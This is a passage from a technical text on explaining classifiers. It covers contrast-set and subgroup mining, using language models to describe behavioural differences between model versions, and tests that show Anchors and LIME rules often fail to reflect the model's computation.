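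## Mining the feature combinations that distinguish one class

A surrogate has to predict the classifier's output for most or all inputs. Data mining gives a less complete description by finding combinations of feature values that are much more common in one class than in the others. Researchers developed these methods to compare groups, such as patients with two kinds of stroke, but the groups can also be the inputs that a classifier puts in different classes. A mining program then needs only a table of inputs and predictions, whereas Anchors has to query the model repeatedly.

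### Contrast sets, emerging patterns and subgroups

Three research communities worked on this task separately and gave their results different names. A contrast set is a conjunction of feature values whose frequency differs meaningfully between groups. An emerging pattern is a conjunction that is much more frequent in one dataset than in another, for example in this year's sales than in last year's. A subgroup is the part of a population that a conjunction describes. It should be as large as possible, and some property of interest should be unusually common or rare in it.

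*Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) illustrates all three with an artificial survey of 14 people, nine of whom approve of some issue.

| Marital status | Sex | Children | Education | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Male | No | Primary | Disapproves |
| Single | Male | Yes | Primary | Disapproves |
| Single | Male | No | Secondary | Disapproves |
| Single | Female | No | University | Approves |
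| Single | Female | Yes | Secondary | Approves |
| Married | Male | No | Primary | Approves |
| Married | Male | Yes | Secondary | Approves |
| Married | Female | Yes | University | Approves |
| Married | Female | No | Primary | Approves |
| Divorced | Male | No | Secondary | Approves |
| Divorced | Female | No | University | Approves |
| Divorced | Female | No | Secondary | Approves |
| Divorced | Male | Yes | Secondary | Disapproves |
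| Divorced | Female | Yes | University | Disapproves |

A pattern's support in a group is the share of the group's members that satisfy it. "Single and male" has a support of 3/5 among those who disapprove and 0 among those who approve. When the groups are a model's predicted classes, support is the same quantity as Watson and colleagues' probability of necessity.

Each community scores patterns in its own way. For a pattern A that is typical of group G1 and less typical of group G2, the usual scores are

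difference in support = support(A, G1) − support(A, G2)

growth rate = support(A, G1) / support(A, G2)

weighted relative accuracy = coverage(A) × (precision(A) − P(G1))

Here P(G1) is the share of all cases that belong to G1, so weighted relative accuracy rewards patterns that are both broad and unusual. The survey gives these values:

| Pattern and answer | Support in that group | Support in the other | Difference | Growth rate | Weighted relative accuracy |
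|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and male, disapproves | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.138 |
| Male, disapproves | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 0.107 |
| Female, approves | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.107 |
| Married, approves | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | infinite | 0.102 |
| Divorced with children, disapproves | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.092 |
| University, approves | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 0.031 |

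The difference in support and weighted relative accuracy put the patterns in the same order. Kralj Novak and colleagues prove that this always happens with two groups, because

weighted relative accuracy = P(G1) × P(G2) × difference in support

and the group sizes are the same for every pattern. Growth rate instead ranks patterns exactly as precision does and ignores how many cases they cover. A pattern with supports of 10% and 1% therefore beats one with supports of 70% and 10%. Subgroup researchers use a variant that can correct this, p/(n + g), where p and n are the numbers of cases that the pattern covers inside and outside the group. With g = 0 it gives the same ranking as growth rate, and a larger g favours broader patterns. In the survey, "male" overtakes "single and male" once g exceeds 9.

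Kralj Novak and colleagues conclude that the three communities were solving essentially the same problem. Finding emerging patterns is the same as finding contrast sets for two groups, and either amounts to two subgroup searches, one for each group. The communities concentrated on different difficulties, with contrast-set researchers paying the most attention to patterns that arise by chance, which matters a great deal when a program tests thousands of candidates.

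### How STUCCO finds contrast sets

Azevedo's *Rules for Contrast Sets* describes the STUCCO algorithm as the standard method. Rules mined separately from each group can be hard to compare, because the two lists may have little in common. Dwyer's 2007 lecture on STUCCO, *Detecting Change in Categorical Data*, gives an example from US census records. An ordinary rule miner found 26,796 rules for people with bachelor's degrees and 1,674 for people with doctorates, so at least 25,122 of the bachelor's rules had no counterpart among the doctorate rules.

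STUCCO avoids this by counting every pattern in all groups at once. It searches a tree whose root is the empty pattern. Each branch adds one condition, in a fixed order so that no combination appears twice. STUCCO counts all patterns with one condition before those with two, and so on.

A pattern has to pass two tests. Its support must differ between at least two groups by a minimum amount δ that the user chooses, which excludes differences too small to matter. The difference must also be larger than chance would plausibly produce. For this, STUCCO uses the chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those to expect if the pattern and the groups were unrelated:

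χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

In an example from Dwyer, 343 of 5,830 people at five university schools scored above 700 on a verbal admissions test. The arts school had 628 of the 5,830 people, so its expected number of high scorers is 343 × 628/5,830, or about 37, and the observed number is 45. Adding up the χ² terms for all schools gives 35.4. If scores and schools were unrelated, a value this high would occur less than once in a million samples.

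To save time, STUCCO abandons a branch when adding more conditions could not produce a pattern that passes its tests. Adding conditions cannot raise a pattern's support, so if the support is below δ in every group, no extension can produce a difference of δ. STUCCO also abandons a branch when the expected counts fall below five, because the chi-square test is unreliable for small counts, or when the highest χ² that any extension could reach is too low.

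Many of the patterns that pass are uninteresting because they follow from shorter ones. In the census data, 81% of people with doctorates were men and 14% were managers. If the two were independent, 11.3% would be male managers, and 10.9% actually were, so the combination adds nothing. STUCCO did report "male and earning over $50,000" because it was more common than the shorter patterns implied. It covered 61.8% of people with doctorates, compared with an implied 58.8%, and 34.8% of those with bachelor's degrees, compared with an implied 28.5%. A simpler test requires a pattern to have higher precision than every shorter pattern it contains. "Single and male" passes, with a precision of 1, compared with 3/5 for "single" and 4/7 for "male".

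### Correcting for the number of patterns tested

A program that tests 1,000 meaningless patterns at the usual 5% level will accept about 50 of them. STUCCO therefore uses a stricter cut-off for longer patterns:

α(l) = min( α / (2^l × C(l)), α(l − 1) )

Here l is the number of conditions, C(l) is the number of patterns of that length that STUCCO tests, and α is the total risk of error that the user accepts. Patterns with one condition get at most half of this risk, those with two get at most a quarter, and so on, which keeps the sum below α.

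Azevedo objects that C(l) is too small because it counts only the patterns that survive STUCCO's earlier filters. One of these filters requires a large difference in support, so the survivors are the patterns most likely to pass the test by chance. The correction should therefore count all the patterns from which STUCCO selected them. Azevedo's version divides α by the maximum pattern length and by the number of possible patterns of the length being tested.

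The survey shows how severe this can be. If being a single man had nothing to do with the answer, the three single men would be a random three of the 14 people. There are 364 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them use only the five who disapprove, so the probability that all three disapprove is 10/364, or 2.7%. This is a one-sided Fisher exact test, which Azevedo prefers to chi-square because it works for small samples and shows which group has the higher support. Taken alone, the result would pass at the 5% level. But the survey has four features and 37 possible pairs of conditions, so Azevedo's cut-off for a pair is 0.05/(4 × 37), or 0.034%. Even a pair that picked out exactly the five people who disapprove would fail, because its probability is 1/2,002, or 0.05%. Kralj Novak and colleagues relaxed the cut-off to 25% to get their example patterns from 14 people.

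With three or more groups, a single chi-square test also does not identify which groups differ. In Azevedo's census example, about 54% of people with bachelor's degrees, 50% of those with master's degrees and 39% of those with doctorates worked roughly 21 to 40 hours a week. STUCCO outputs this as one highly significant pattern, but only the difference between bachelor's degrees and doctorates is significant in Azevedo's pairwise tests.

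### When a pattern is not what the model uses

Kralj Novak and colleagues also print a decision tree that a standard program learned from the survey. The tree starts with marital status:

- If the person is married, it predicts "approves".
- If the person is single, it predicts "approves" for a woman and "disapproves" for a man.
- If the person is divorced, it predicts "disapproves" for someone with children and "approves" for someone without.

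The tree classifies all 14 people correctly. Suppose it is the model that needs explaining. "Female, therefore approves" is one of the strongest patterns in its predictions and fits six of the seven women. But the tree uses sex only for single people, and four of those six women are married or divorced. It would be wrong to tell a divorced woman without children that the tree predicted her approval because she is a woman, since it makes the same prediction for a divorced man without children.

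Setting everyone's sex to female in the survey data makes the tree predict 12 approvals, and setting it to male makes it predict seven. The predictions change only for the five single people. So the pattern reflects a real effect of sex on the predictions, but only for about a third of the people.

Some patterns involve features that the model never uses. For the survey, the subgroup-discovery program Apriori-SD reported "university, therefore approves". Three of the four people with a university education do approve, but the tree doesn't use education. All four are women, so none is among the single men for whom the tree always predicts disapproval.

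### Mining predictions instead of true labels

As with surrogates, explaining a model means mining its predictions instead of the true labels. This makes no difference for the tree, whose predictions match the true labels for all 14 people. It does matter for a cruder model that predicts "approves" for every woman and "disapproves" for every man, which is right for ten of the 14. "Married, therefore approves" has no exceptions in the true labels, but it does not hold in this model's predictions, because two of the four married people are men.

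Using predictions also removes the problem of small samples, since a researcher can have the model classify new inputs, as TREPAN does. For the tree, the researcher can easily go through all 36 possible combinations of feature values.

Correlated features remain a problem as long as the inputs come from recorded data. The cruder model uses only sex, but it predicts "approves" for all four people with a university education because they are all women. The rule "university, therefore approves" thus has a precision of 1 and an infinite growth rate, even though the model ignores education. Comparing the pattern with shorter ones doesn't remove it, because "university" is its only condition and "female" isn't part of it. A significance test doesn't help either, because it guards against coincidences in a sample. If university graduates in the whole population were mostly women, a larger sample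 would only make the pattern more significant. Changing people's education but not their sex would break the correlation and show that education doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Some methods look for the best pattern for each case instead of each class. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) learns one optimal rule for every training example and likens the results to the local explanations that LORE produces. If the best rule is the most precise one, with ties broken by coverage, the divorced women without children in the survey get "female and no children, therefore approves". This rule covers four people, while "divorced and no children", the path the tree follows, covers only three. Choosing a rule for its coverage can therefore favour one that doesn't match the model's path. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that a large collection of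 such rules is hard to interpret as a description of the whole.

### Patterns in a classifier's errors

The groups can also be the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents Premise, a program designed to find word combinations typical of a language classifier's mistakes. When the data contain thousands of different words, ordinary pattern miners tend to return hundreds or thousands of overlapping patterns. Premise is meant to return a short list.

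Premise chooses the set of patterns that describes the data in the fewest bits. In the survey, suppose "single man" counts as one yes-or-no feature. A receiver already knows who disapproves, and a sender must specify which three of the 14 people are single men. If the sender ignores the answers, there are 364 possibilities, so the message takes log₂ 364, or 8.5 bits. If both know that all three are among the five who disapprove, only ten possibilities remain, and the message takes 3.3 bits. The reduction of 5.2 bits is the ratio 10/364 from the exact test, expressed on a log scale. Describing the pattern itself also takes bits, so Premise adds a pattern only if the total gets shorter. A second pattern that covers the same cases saves few bits, which keeps the list free of repetition.

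Premise starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges patterns. It also discards candidates with a p-value of 0.01 or more on Fisher's test. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct this filter for the number of tests and rely on the bit count to reject patterns that pass by chance. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour". Premise recovered nearly all the known patterns in artificial data with 1,000 features.

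Premise was applied to Visual7W, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures and was right 54% of the time. Its errors were concentrated in questions containing "how many", "what color" or "on top of". A newer system, LXMERT, also had trouble with counting, but Premise found no patterns about colour or position in its errors. The patterns in Visual7W's correct answers showed that it did well on questions about who took the photo, where the answer is nearly always "photographer", and on questions about the time on a clock, where the expected answer was usually a placeholder for an unknown word.

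Another test used a program that marks names in text. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 on the kind of news text it was trained on and 0.61 on a broader collection. Premise summarised the program's errors in 190 patterns within a few hours. Anchors took several days on a modern graphics processor and produced about 4,100 different rules. Anchors is designed to explain each prediction, while Premise is designed to find what the errors have in common.

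Hedderich and colleagues then took the 50 best patterns, picked five sentences containing each, and trained the program further on them. Over 20 repetitions, the average F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. The patterns point to useful training data, but the test doesn't isolate their value, because choosing any sentences that the program gets wrong might also have beaten a random choice. Not every pattern indicates a fault in the program. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" appeared because the new collection contains Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names.

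### Letting a language model propose the difference

Word patterns cannot easily express differences in tone or reasoning. A language model can read two sets of texts and describe in a sentence how they differ, but the description may be wrong.

In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models and pattern miners find differences the researchers had planted between sets of texts. In one test, a language model wrote stories about doctors, and the researchers changed the pronouns so that half of the doctors in one set and 80% in the other were men. With ten stories per set, GPT-4o and the larger of two Llama models detected the difference, but the pattern miner Premise did not. With 50 or more stories per set, Premise detected it every time, while GPT-4o could no longer process all the full texts at once.

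The language models' success with ten stories is not very impressive. If five of ten doctors are men in one set and eight of ten in the other, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in six, so a cautious method should not report it. On a harder test with phrases of up to ten words or symbols, Premise had an F1 score of only 0.37, often because it found just part of a phrase. The other miners scored 0. The language models were not tested because the texts were too long for them.

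Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let a language model propose differences and then test them statistically. Their system compares a model before and after some change, such as further training:

1. Group the prompts by topic and have both versions answer each one.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask for a description of how the versions differ.
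3. Give a judge, also a language model, this description and a new answer without revealing its source. The judge scores from 0 to 100 which version the answer fits better.
4. Test whether the scores separate the two versions, with a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted descriptions.

In an experiment with known differences, one copy of a model was instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, and the search for the difference used prompts about the other 35. Nearly every topic yielded a description that passed the test. In every run, at least one description named the right persona, but on average only 65% of the topics yielded one that did.

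The remaining descriptions are the counterpart of "female, therefore approves". They usually mentioned related but vaguer traits, yet still separated the two versions well. The researchers measured separation by how often the judge ranked a random pair of answers correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. Descriptions that named the persona averaged 0.96, and the others averaged 0.90. A description can therefore pass a blind test without identifying what the researchers changed.

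The system also found side effects that nobody had introduced on purpose. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a version of Llama 3, the edited model tended to describe entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. For a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from prompts about personality and values passed. This suggests that false alarms are rare, though the prompts may have missed real differences. On another set of prompts, about ten of 50 descriptions passed, with an average score of 0.59, so the difference was detectable but small.

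Accepted descriptions often combine several traits, because each additional clue helps the judge. One description contrasted a model that digresses, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses harmful statements with one that reasons step by step and stresses its ethical limits. The test scores the description as a whole, so a description can score well because of one accurate clause even if the others contribute nothing. Pope and colleagues caution that some clauses may not be accurate causal accounts, and propose testing the themes separately in future work.

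## How often the rules hold when they are checked

### When one answer is much more common

A model that nearly always gives the same answer is easy to imitate. Suppose a bank's model approves 95 of every 100 applications. A surrogate that always answers "approve" agrees with the model 95% of the time but cannot explain any refusal. Single rules have the same problem. If eye colour has nothing to do with the model's decisions, the rule "if the applicant has brown eyes, the model approves" has a precision of about 0.95, which is the usual threshold for an anchor.

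A fairer measure takes account of the agreement that would arise by chance. One common choice is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the model and the surrogate would agree if each kept its own rate of approvals but their answers were unrelated. For the constant surrogate, agreement and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. Suppose a better surrogate refuses four of the 100 applicants, three of whom the model also refuses. Its agreement is 97%, only two points higher than the constant surrogate's, but its chance agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.914, so kappa is 0.65. Even this surrogate misses two of the model's five refusals. Reporting agreement separately for each class shows this, with 99% for approvals and 60% for refusals.

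A single rule's precision should be compared with the share of all inputs that the model assigns to the rule's class. A precision of 0.96 is only slightly better than that baseline if the model assigns the class to 95% of inputs, but much better if it assigns the class to 10%. Weighted relative accuracy, the score from subgroup discovery, includes this comparison.

### Breaking a rule's conditions

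High precision also does not show that a prediction depends on the rule's conditions. Suppose a loan model approves anyone with a good credit score and a steady job, and anyone with a large deposit and a guarantor. One applicant has all four. The rule "good credit score and steady job, therefore approved" holds without exception, but the model would still approve this applicant without the good score and steady job, because of the deposit and guarantor.

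A rule-breaking test can detect this. The tester keeps everything outside the rule as it is, changes the rule's own features so that at least one condition fails, and records how often the prediction changes:

breaking rate = P( f(z) ≠ f(x) | z agrees with x outside the rule, and A(z) = 0 )

There are three ways to break the example rule: a poor score, no steady job, or both. None of them changes the decision, so the breaking rate is 0. For an applicant without a guarantor, all three lead to a refusal, and the rate is 1. The rule and its precision are the same in both cases.

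The result depends on how the tester breaks the rule. For the two-of-three classifier and the input 111, breaking only one condition of the rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" leaves the output unchanged, because x3 is still 1. Only breaking both conditions reverses the output, so the output changes at a rate of 1/3 if all three ways of breaking the rule count equally. The replacement value also matters, since lowering an income to just below a cut-off may have a different effect from setting it to zero. Deleting words from a sentence can change a prediction because the remaining words no longer form normal text. Testers can guard against this by also altering the same number of features outside the rule and comparing how often the prediction changes in each case.

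### Counting the exceptions to anchors

Anchors gives an estimated precision with every rule. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), checked these estimates on binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. Each unit in such a network effectively checks whether enough of its inputs have the right sign. A program can therefore translate the whole network into a logical formula. Narodytska and colleagues combined this formula with one for the rule and one for the permitted inputs, and counted the solutions:

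counted precision = (permitted inputs that satisfy the rule and get its class) / (permitted inputs that satisfy the rule)

The networks had only about 25 units per layer, but the formulas had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses. Exact counting was not practical, so the researchers used an approximate counting program, ApproxMC3. With the settings they chose, its formal guarantee is that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth at least 80% of the time, which is too loose to establish the gaps they report. They rely instead on earlier tests in which the error was about 4%, and on similar results in their own preliminary runs.

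They explained 300 random inputs from each of the three datasets Ribeiro and colleagues had used, with the threshold at 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of just over 0.99. The table shows how far, on average, the counted precision was from the reported precision.

| Data | Gap over all combinations of features | Gap near the explained input |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
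| Rearrest (recidivism) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loans (lending) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The counted precision over all combinations was therefore roughly 0.65 for income, 0.74 for rearrest and 0.86 for loans. On average, an anchor for the income model failed on about one in three of the inputs it covered.

As Narodytska and colleagues expected, anchors did better near the explained input. But they defined "near" loosely, to include every input that satisfies the rule and differs from the original in at most half of the remaining features. If ten features remain and each has four possible values, about three quarters of these inputs differ from the original in exactly five features, the most allowed. The second column therefore still mostly concerns people quite unlike the one whose prediction Anchors explained.

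Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would estimate the count over all combinations very efficiently, so a counting program is not really necessary. Anyone who can query a model can repeat this check by drawing random values for the features outside the rule. The counting method is more useful when the permitted inputs have to meet further constraints, because random draws may then rarely produce a permitted input.

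### Searching for a single counterexample

In the same year, Ignatiev and colleagues applied a stricter test to boosted trees, using a solver to look for any exception. They tested one explanation for each distinct input in five datasets, and did the same for LIME.

LIME produces weights instead of rules, so the researchers converted its output into rules. They set LIME to return as many features as a proven rule for that input contains, and used the input's values for those features as conditions. In the table, "too long" means the rule has no exceptions but contains an unnecessary condition. All figures except the number of inputs are percentages.

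| Data | Inputs | Anchors, has a counterexample | Anchors, too long | Anchors, valid and minimal | LIME, has a counterexample | LIME, too long | LIME, valid and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 |
| Loans (lending) | 4,414 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 3,696 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
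| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 |

LIME had fewer counterexamples than Anchors on four of the five datasets, which surprised Ignatiev and colleagues because Ribeiro and colleagues had designed Anchors as an improvement on LIME. Length probably explains much of the difference. LIME's explanations were set to the length of the proven rules, which averaged 4.2 conditions on the income data and 4.4 on the COMPAS data, while anchors averaged 2.8 and 2.2. A rule that fixes more features leaves less room for exceptions. On the loan data, where the lengths were almost equal, Anchors did far better than LIME. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method picks better features.

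### One exception and low precision are different failures

The figure of 99.4% for the first rearrest dataset means that nearly every anchor had at least one exception, not that anchors gave the wrong answer 99.4% of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, a rule that covers a million equally likely inputs could have up to 50,000 exceptions and still be a correct anchor, but the solver would reject it after finding one.

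A single counterexample refutes the claim that a rule always holds, but Anchors was never meant to support that claim. A counted precision of 0.65, however, is far below the threshold on the inputs counted. Counterexample rates and precision gaps need not rank datasets in the same order. A smaller share of anchors had a counterexample on the income data than on the rearrest data (80.5% against 99.4%), but the average gap in precision was larger (0.34 against 0.25). This comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different kinds of model.

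How many exceptions a rule can have depends on how someone will use it. If a lender tells an applicant that the model refuses everyone with a certain combination of features, the statement is false as soon as the model approves one real person with that combination. A developer who wants a rough idea of the model's behavior can accept a few exceptions, but not a rule that fails a third of the time.

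### Tests on models whose rule is known

Neither kind of check shows whether the features in a rule are the ones the model used for a particular input. This is hard to test because, as *Unifying VXAI* points out, there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. If an explanation looks odd, either the explanation or the model may be wrong. A wrong explanation is harder to notice when it is plausible.

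Researchers can avoid this difficulty by explaining a model they already understand. Lopardo and colleagues did so with simple text classifiers, and found that Anchors dropped the word "very" from a rule when the word occurred often enough. Decision trees allow the same kind of check on ordinary data, because the path each input takes to a leaf shows exactly which features the tree tested.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, ran Anchors on decision trees for seven datasets, explaining up to 500 inputs from each. They recorded the share of features in each anchor that the tree had not tested for that input. They also calculated each anchor's precision, treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely. A program can do this exactly for a tree by counting the inputs that satisfy the rule at each leaf, then adding up those that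 get the same class as the explained input.

Anchors ran twice on each dataset, once drawing replacement values from the original training data and once from uniformly sampled data. The columns for path and rule length give averages, and the others give percentages.

| Data | Questions on the tree's path | Conditions in the anchor, training data | Features not tested, training data | Precision, training data | Features not tested, uniform data | Precision, uniform data |
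|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 10.7 | 7.0 | 26.8 | 76.8 | 29.4 | 93.7 |
| Skin diseases (dermatology) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 | 43.2 | 87.2 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 6.6 | 7.9 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 16.6 | 97.3 |
| Letters (letter) | 11.8 | 13.2 | 43.1 | 71.3 | 47.3 | 66.3 |
| Soybean diseases (soybean) | 7.3 | 8.6 | 55.4 | 33.6 | 66.0 | 75.0 |
| Spam (spambase) | 8.5 | 6.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 65.3 |
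| Textures (texture) | 6.6 | 16.5 | 80.6 | 32.2 | 84.4 | 31.6 |

On average, between 16.6% and 86.2% of the features in an anchor were ones the tree had not tested, depending on the dataset and the source of samples. Among the checks described here, this is the most direct evidence on whether the rules reflect the computation, and it is unfavourable. For the spam classifier, most of the features in an anchor were not ones the tree had tested.

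The length of the rules explains part of the mismatch. On the texture data, the average anchor had 16.5 conditions and the average path only 6.6 questions, so about 60% of the conditions had to be about untested features even if the anchor included every tested one. Length does not explain the results for skin diseases or spam, where the anchors made from training data were shorter than the paths, but more than half of the anchors' features were still ones the tree had not tested.

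A correct rule can include a feature that the tree did not test for a particular prediction. The rule "female and no children, therefore approves" from the survey of 14 people covers divorced women, although the tree does not test their sex. The rule has no exceptions among the 36 possible combinations, and it is minimal because dropping either condition would create some. It includes sex because it leaves out marital status, and the tree does test sex for single people. However, the rule does not describe the steps that led to a divorced woman's prediction.

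Izza and colleagues also tested their own method, which starts with the features on the path and drops as many as it can while keeping the precision above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, its rules averaged between 3.8 and 8.0 conditions, with precisions between 96.5% and 99.8%. Each rule took about a hundredth of a second or less to compute, whereas Anchors took between about one second and 14 minutes. The method's rules never include untested features because it is designed to consider only tested ones. Its precision results are more informative, since they show that short, accurate rules existed for these trees. Unlike Anchors, however, the method needs access to the tree.

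### Which inputs should count

The main objection to these checks is that they test anchors on inputs the rules were not meant to cover. Anchors estimates precision using values from real data, while the counts give equal weight to every combination of values, including, in the income data, unmarried women whose family role is "husband". A rule that fails only on such combinations would still work in practice.

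The earlier results on real cases support this objection. On held-out data from the same three datasets, Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors for neural networks had precisions between 93.4% and 96.7%, far above the counted precisions. The networks were different, but the change in inputs is the most likely reason for most of the drop. For people like those in the data, the anchors' precision was close to their threshold.

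Counting all combinations equally also makes a rule's precision depend on how someone coded the features. For example, the anchor for the pit viper is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". The model uses only two of those features, milk and fins, which leaves five yes-or-no questions and 32 combinations of answers. Only three combinations lead to "reptile", so the rule's precision is 3/32, or 9%. But one of the five questions is whether the animal has six legs, and the feature behind it has six recorded values (0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8). If each number of legs counts equally, having six becomes less common, and the same rule for the same model has a precision of 5/32, or 16%.

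The same example also shows that the objection does not apply to every failure, because this anchor fails on common animals as well as impossible ones. The toad breaks the rule, and so does an ordinary bird. A bird has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, so it meets the rule's conditions, but its feathers give "bird" a much higher score than "reptile" can reach.

Anchors also uses inputs that differ from real ones. Its search overwrites values in real rows, which can produce contradictory combinations such as an unmarried husband. If a user objects to the solver's inputs as unrealistic, the same objection applies to the precision that Anchors reports.

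The tests on decision trees suggest that the choice of inputs is only part of the problem. When Anchors received uniform data, the search and the check used the same kind of inputs, so precision should have been about 95% or higher. It was 97.3% for chess endgames and 93.7% for income, but only 65.3% for spam and 31.6% for textures. Izza and colleagues note that the Anchors software can generate samples outside the distribution it was given. Another possible cause is binning, which can make the search keep adding conditions without ever reaching the threshold. This would fit the very long rules for textures, where the features are numerical measurements, and the high precision for chess endgames, where nearly all features are yes-or-no. Binning cannot explain the low precision for soybeans (75.0%), though, because those data consist of categories.

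A solver can exclude impossible inputs if someone specifies them, but neither of the 2019 studies tried to exclude implausible combinations such as unmarried husbands. Narodytska and colleagues describe finding a formula for realistic inputs as a separate research problem. Their figures therefore do not show how many of the exceptions could happen in practice. A more informative test would add constraints such as "husbands are married men" and count the exceptions again.

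How much unusual inputs matter also depends on how the rule is used. A rule about today's loan applicants only needs to hold for those applicants. But the mix of applicants may change, clerks make errors, and a fraudster may choose an odd combination of answers because the model handles it badly. An auditor looking for such weaknesses needs to know about exceptions that don't appear in last year's data. The 2019 results are good evidence against treating an anchor as a general law about a model, but much weaker evidence against using it to predict the model's answers on familiar cases.

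### Newer tests

*ReasonX* (2026) also compared its method with Anchors at two lower precision thresholds. At thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the anchors had an average precision of 0.887, 0.893 and 0.930. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 thus increased average precision by only about 0.04, while average coverage fell from 0.234 to 0.174 and average length grew from 1.62 to 2.66 conditions. Average precision was above the lowest threshold but below the other two, by 0.007 and 0.020. These shortfalls are much smaller than the gap of 0.34 that Narodytska and colleagues found on income data, though the models and measurements differ.

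Other recent work repeats the criticism of Anchors without testing it. Fernandes and Rocha compared Anchors with their own rules for linear models on ten datasets and describe the anchors as "shorter but unfaithful". But they measured only length and running time, not fidelity, on the grounds that their own rules are correct by construction. Anchors have no such guarantee, which is a good reason to check them but does not show how often they fail.

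All the exact checks above cover decision trees, boosted trees and small networks, so their percentages may not hold for a large language model.

### When tests of fidelity disagree

*Unifying VXAI* identified 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. It found no consensus on which to use. The choice matters because the measures can contradict each other even on simple cases.

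Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three well-known measures by showing that each pair can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures apply to any explanation that names a set of features. If s is the model's probability for the predicted class, they are

sufficiency = s(original input) − s(input with only the named features)

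comprehensiveness = s(original input) − s(input without the named features)

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The third measure, infidelity, applies to weights like LIME's. It is computed by altering the input many times and comparing the change in the model's score with the change the weights predict. A rule has no weights, so infidelity cannot be computed for it.

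Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as they do for the loan applicant with all four advantages. Suppose that removing a feature means the applicant loses that advantage.

| Named features | Decision with only these | Decision without these |
|---|---|---|
| Good score and steady job | Approved | Approved |
| Good score and large deposit | Refused | Refused |

Sufficiency ranks "good score and steady job" higher, because those two features are enough for approval. Comprehensiveness ranks "good score and large deposit" higher, because removing those two breaks both routes to approval. Both rankings are correct, because the first pair is an abductive explanation and the second a contrastive one, and these answer different questions. Precision ranks the pairs as sufficiency does: it is 1 for the first pair and, with all combinations equally likely, 3/4 for the second. A rule-breaking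 test that removes both named features ranks them as comprehensiveness does.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form to show where they differ. Each measure specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some test whether weights predict changes in the score, others whether disturbing the named features changes the score, and others whether those features alone keep it high. The analysis covers weights and selected features rather than rules, but a rule also names features, so the same choices arise.

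They argue that better measurement could not remove the disagreement. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features does not specify the claim. It could mean that these features were enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depended on them. Which claim is the right one to test has to depend on the explanation's intended use. The argument is convincing for the measures they analyse, which only compare a model's outputs, but they leave out tests that change the model itself.

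The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in risk score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score but separately add nothing. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

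Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons given. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A test that breaks one condition at a time would rank these two factors first. But when two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test assigns no importance to either.

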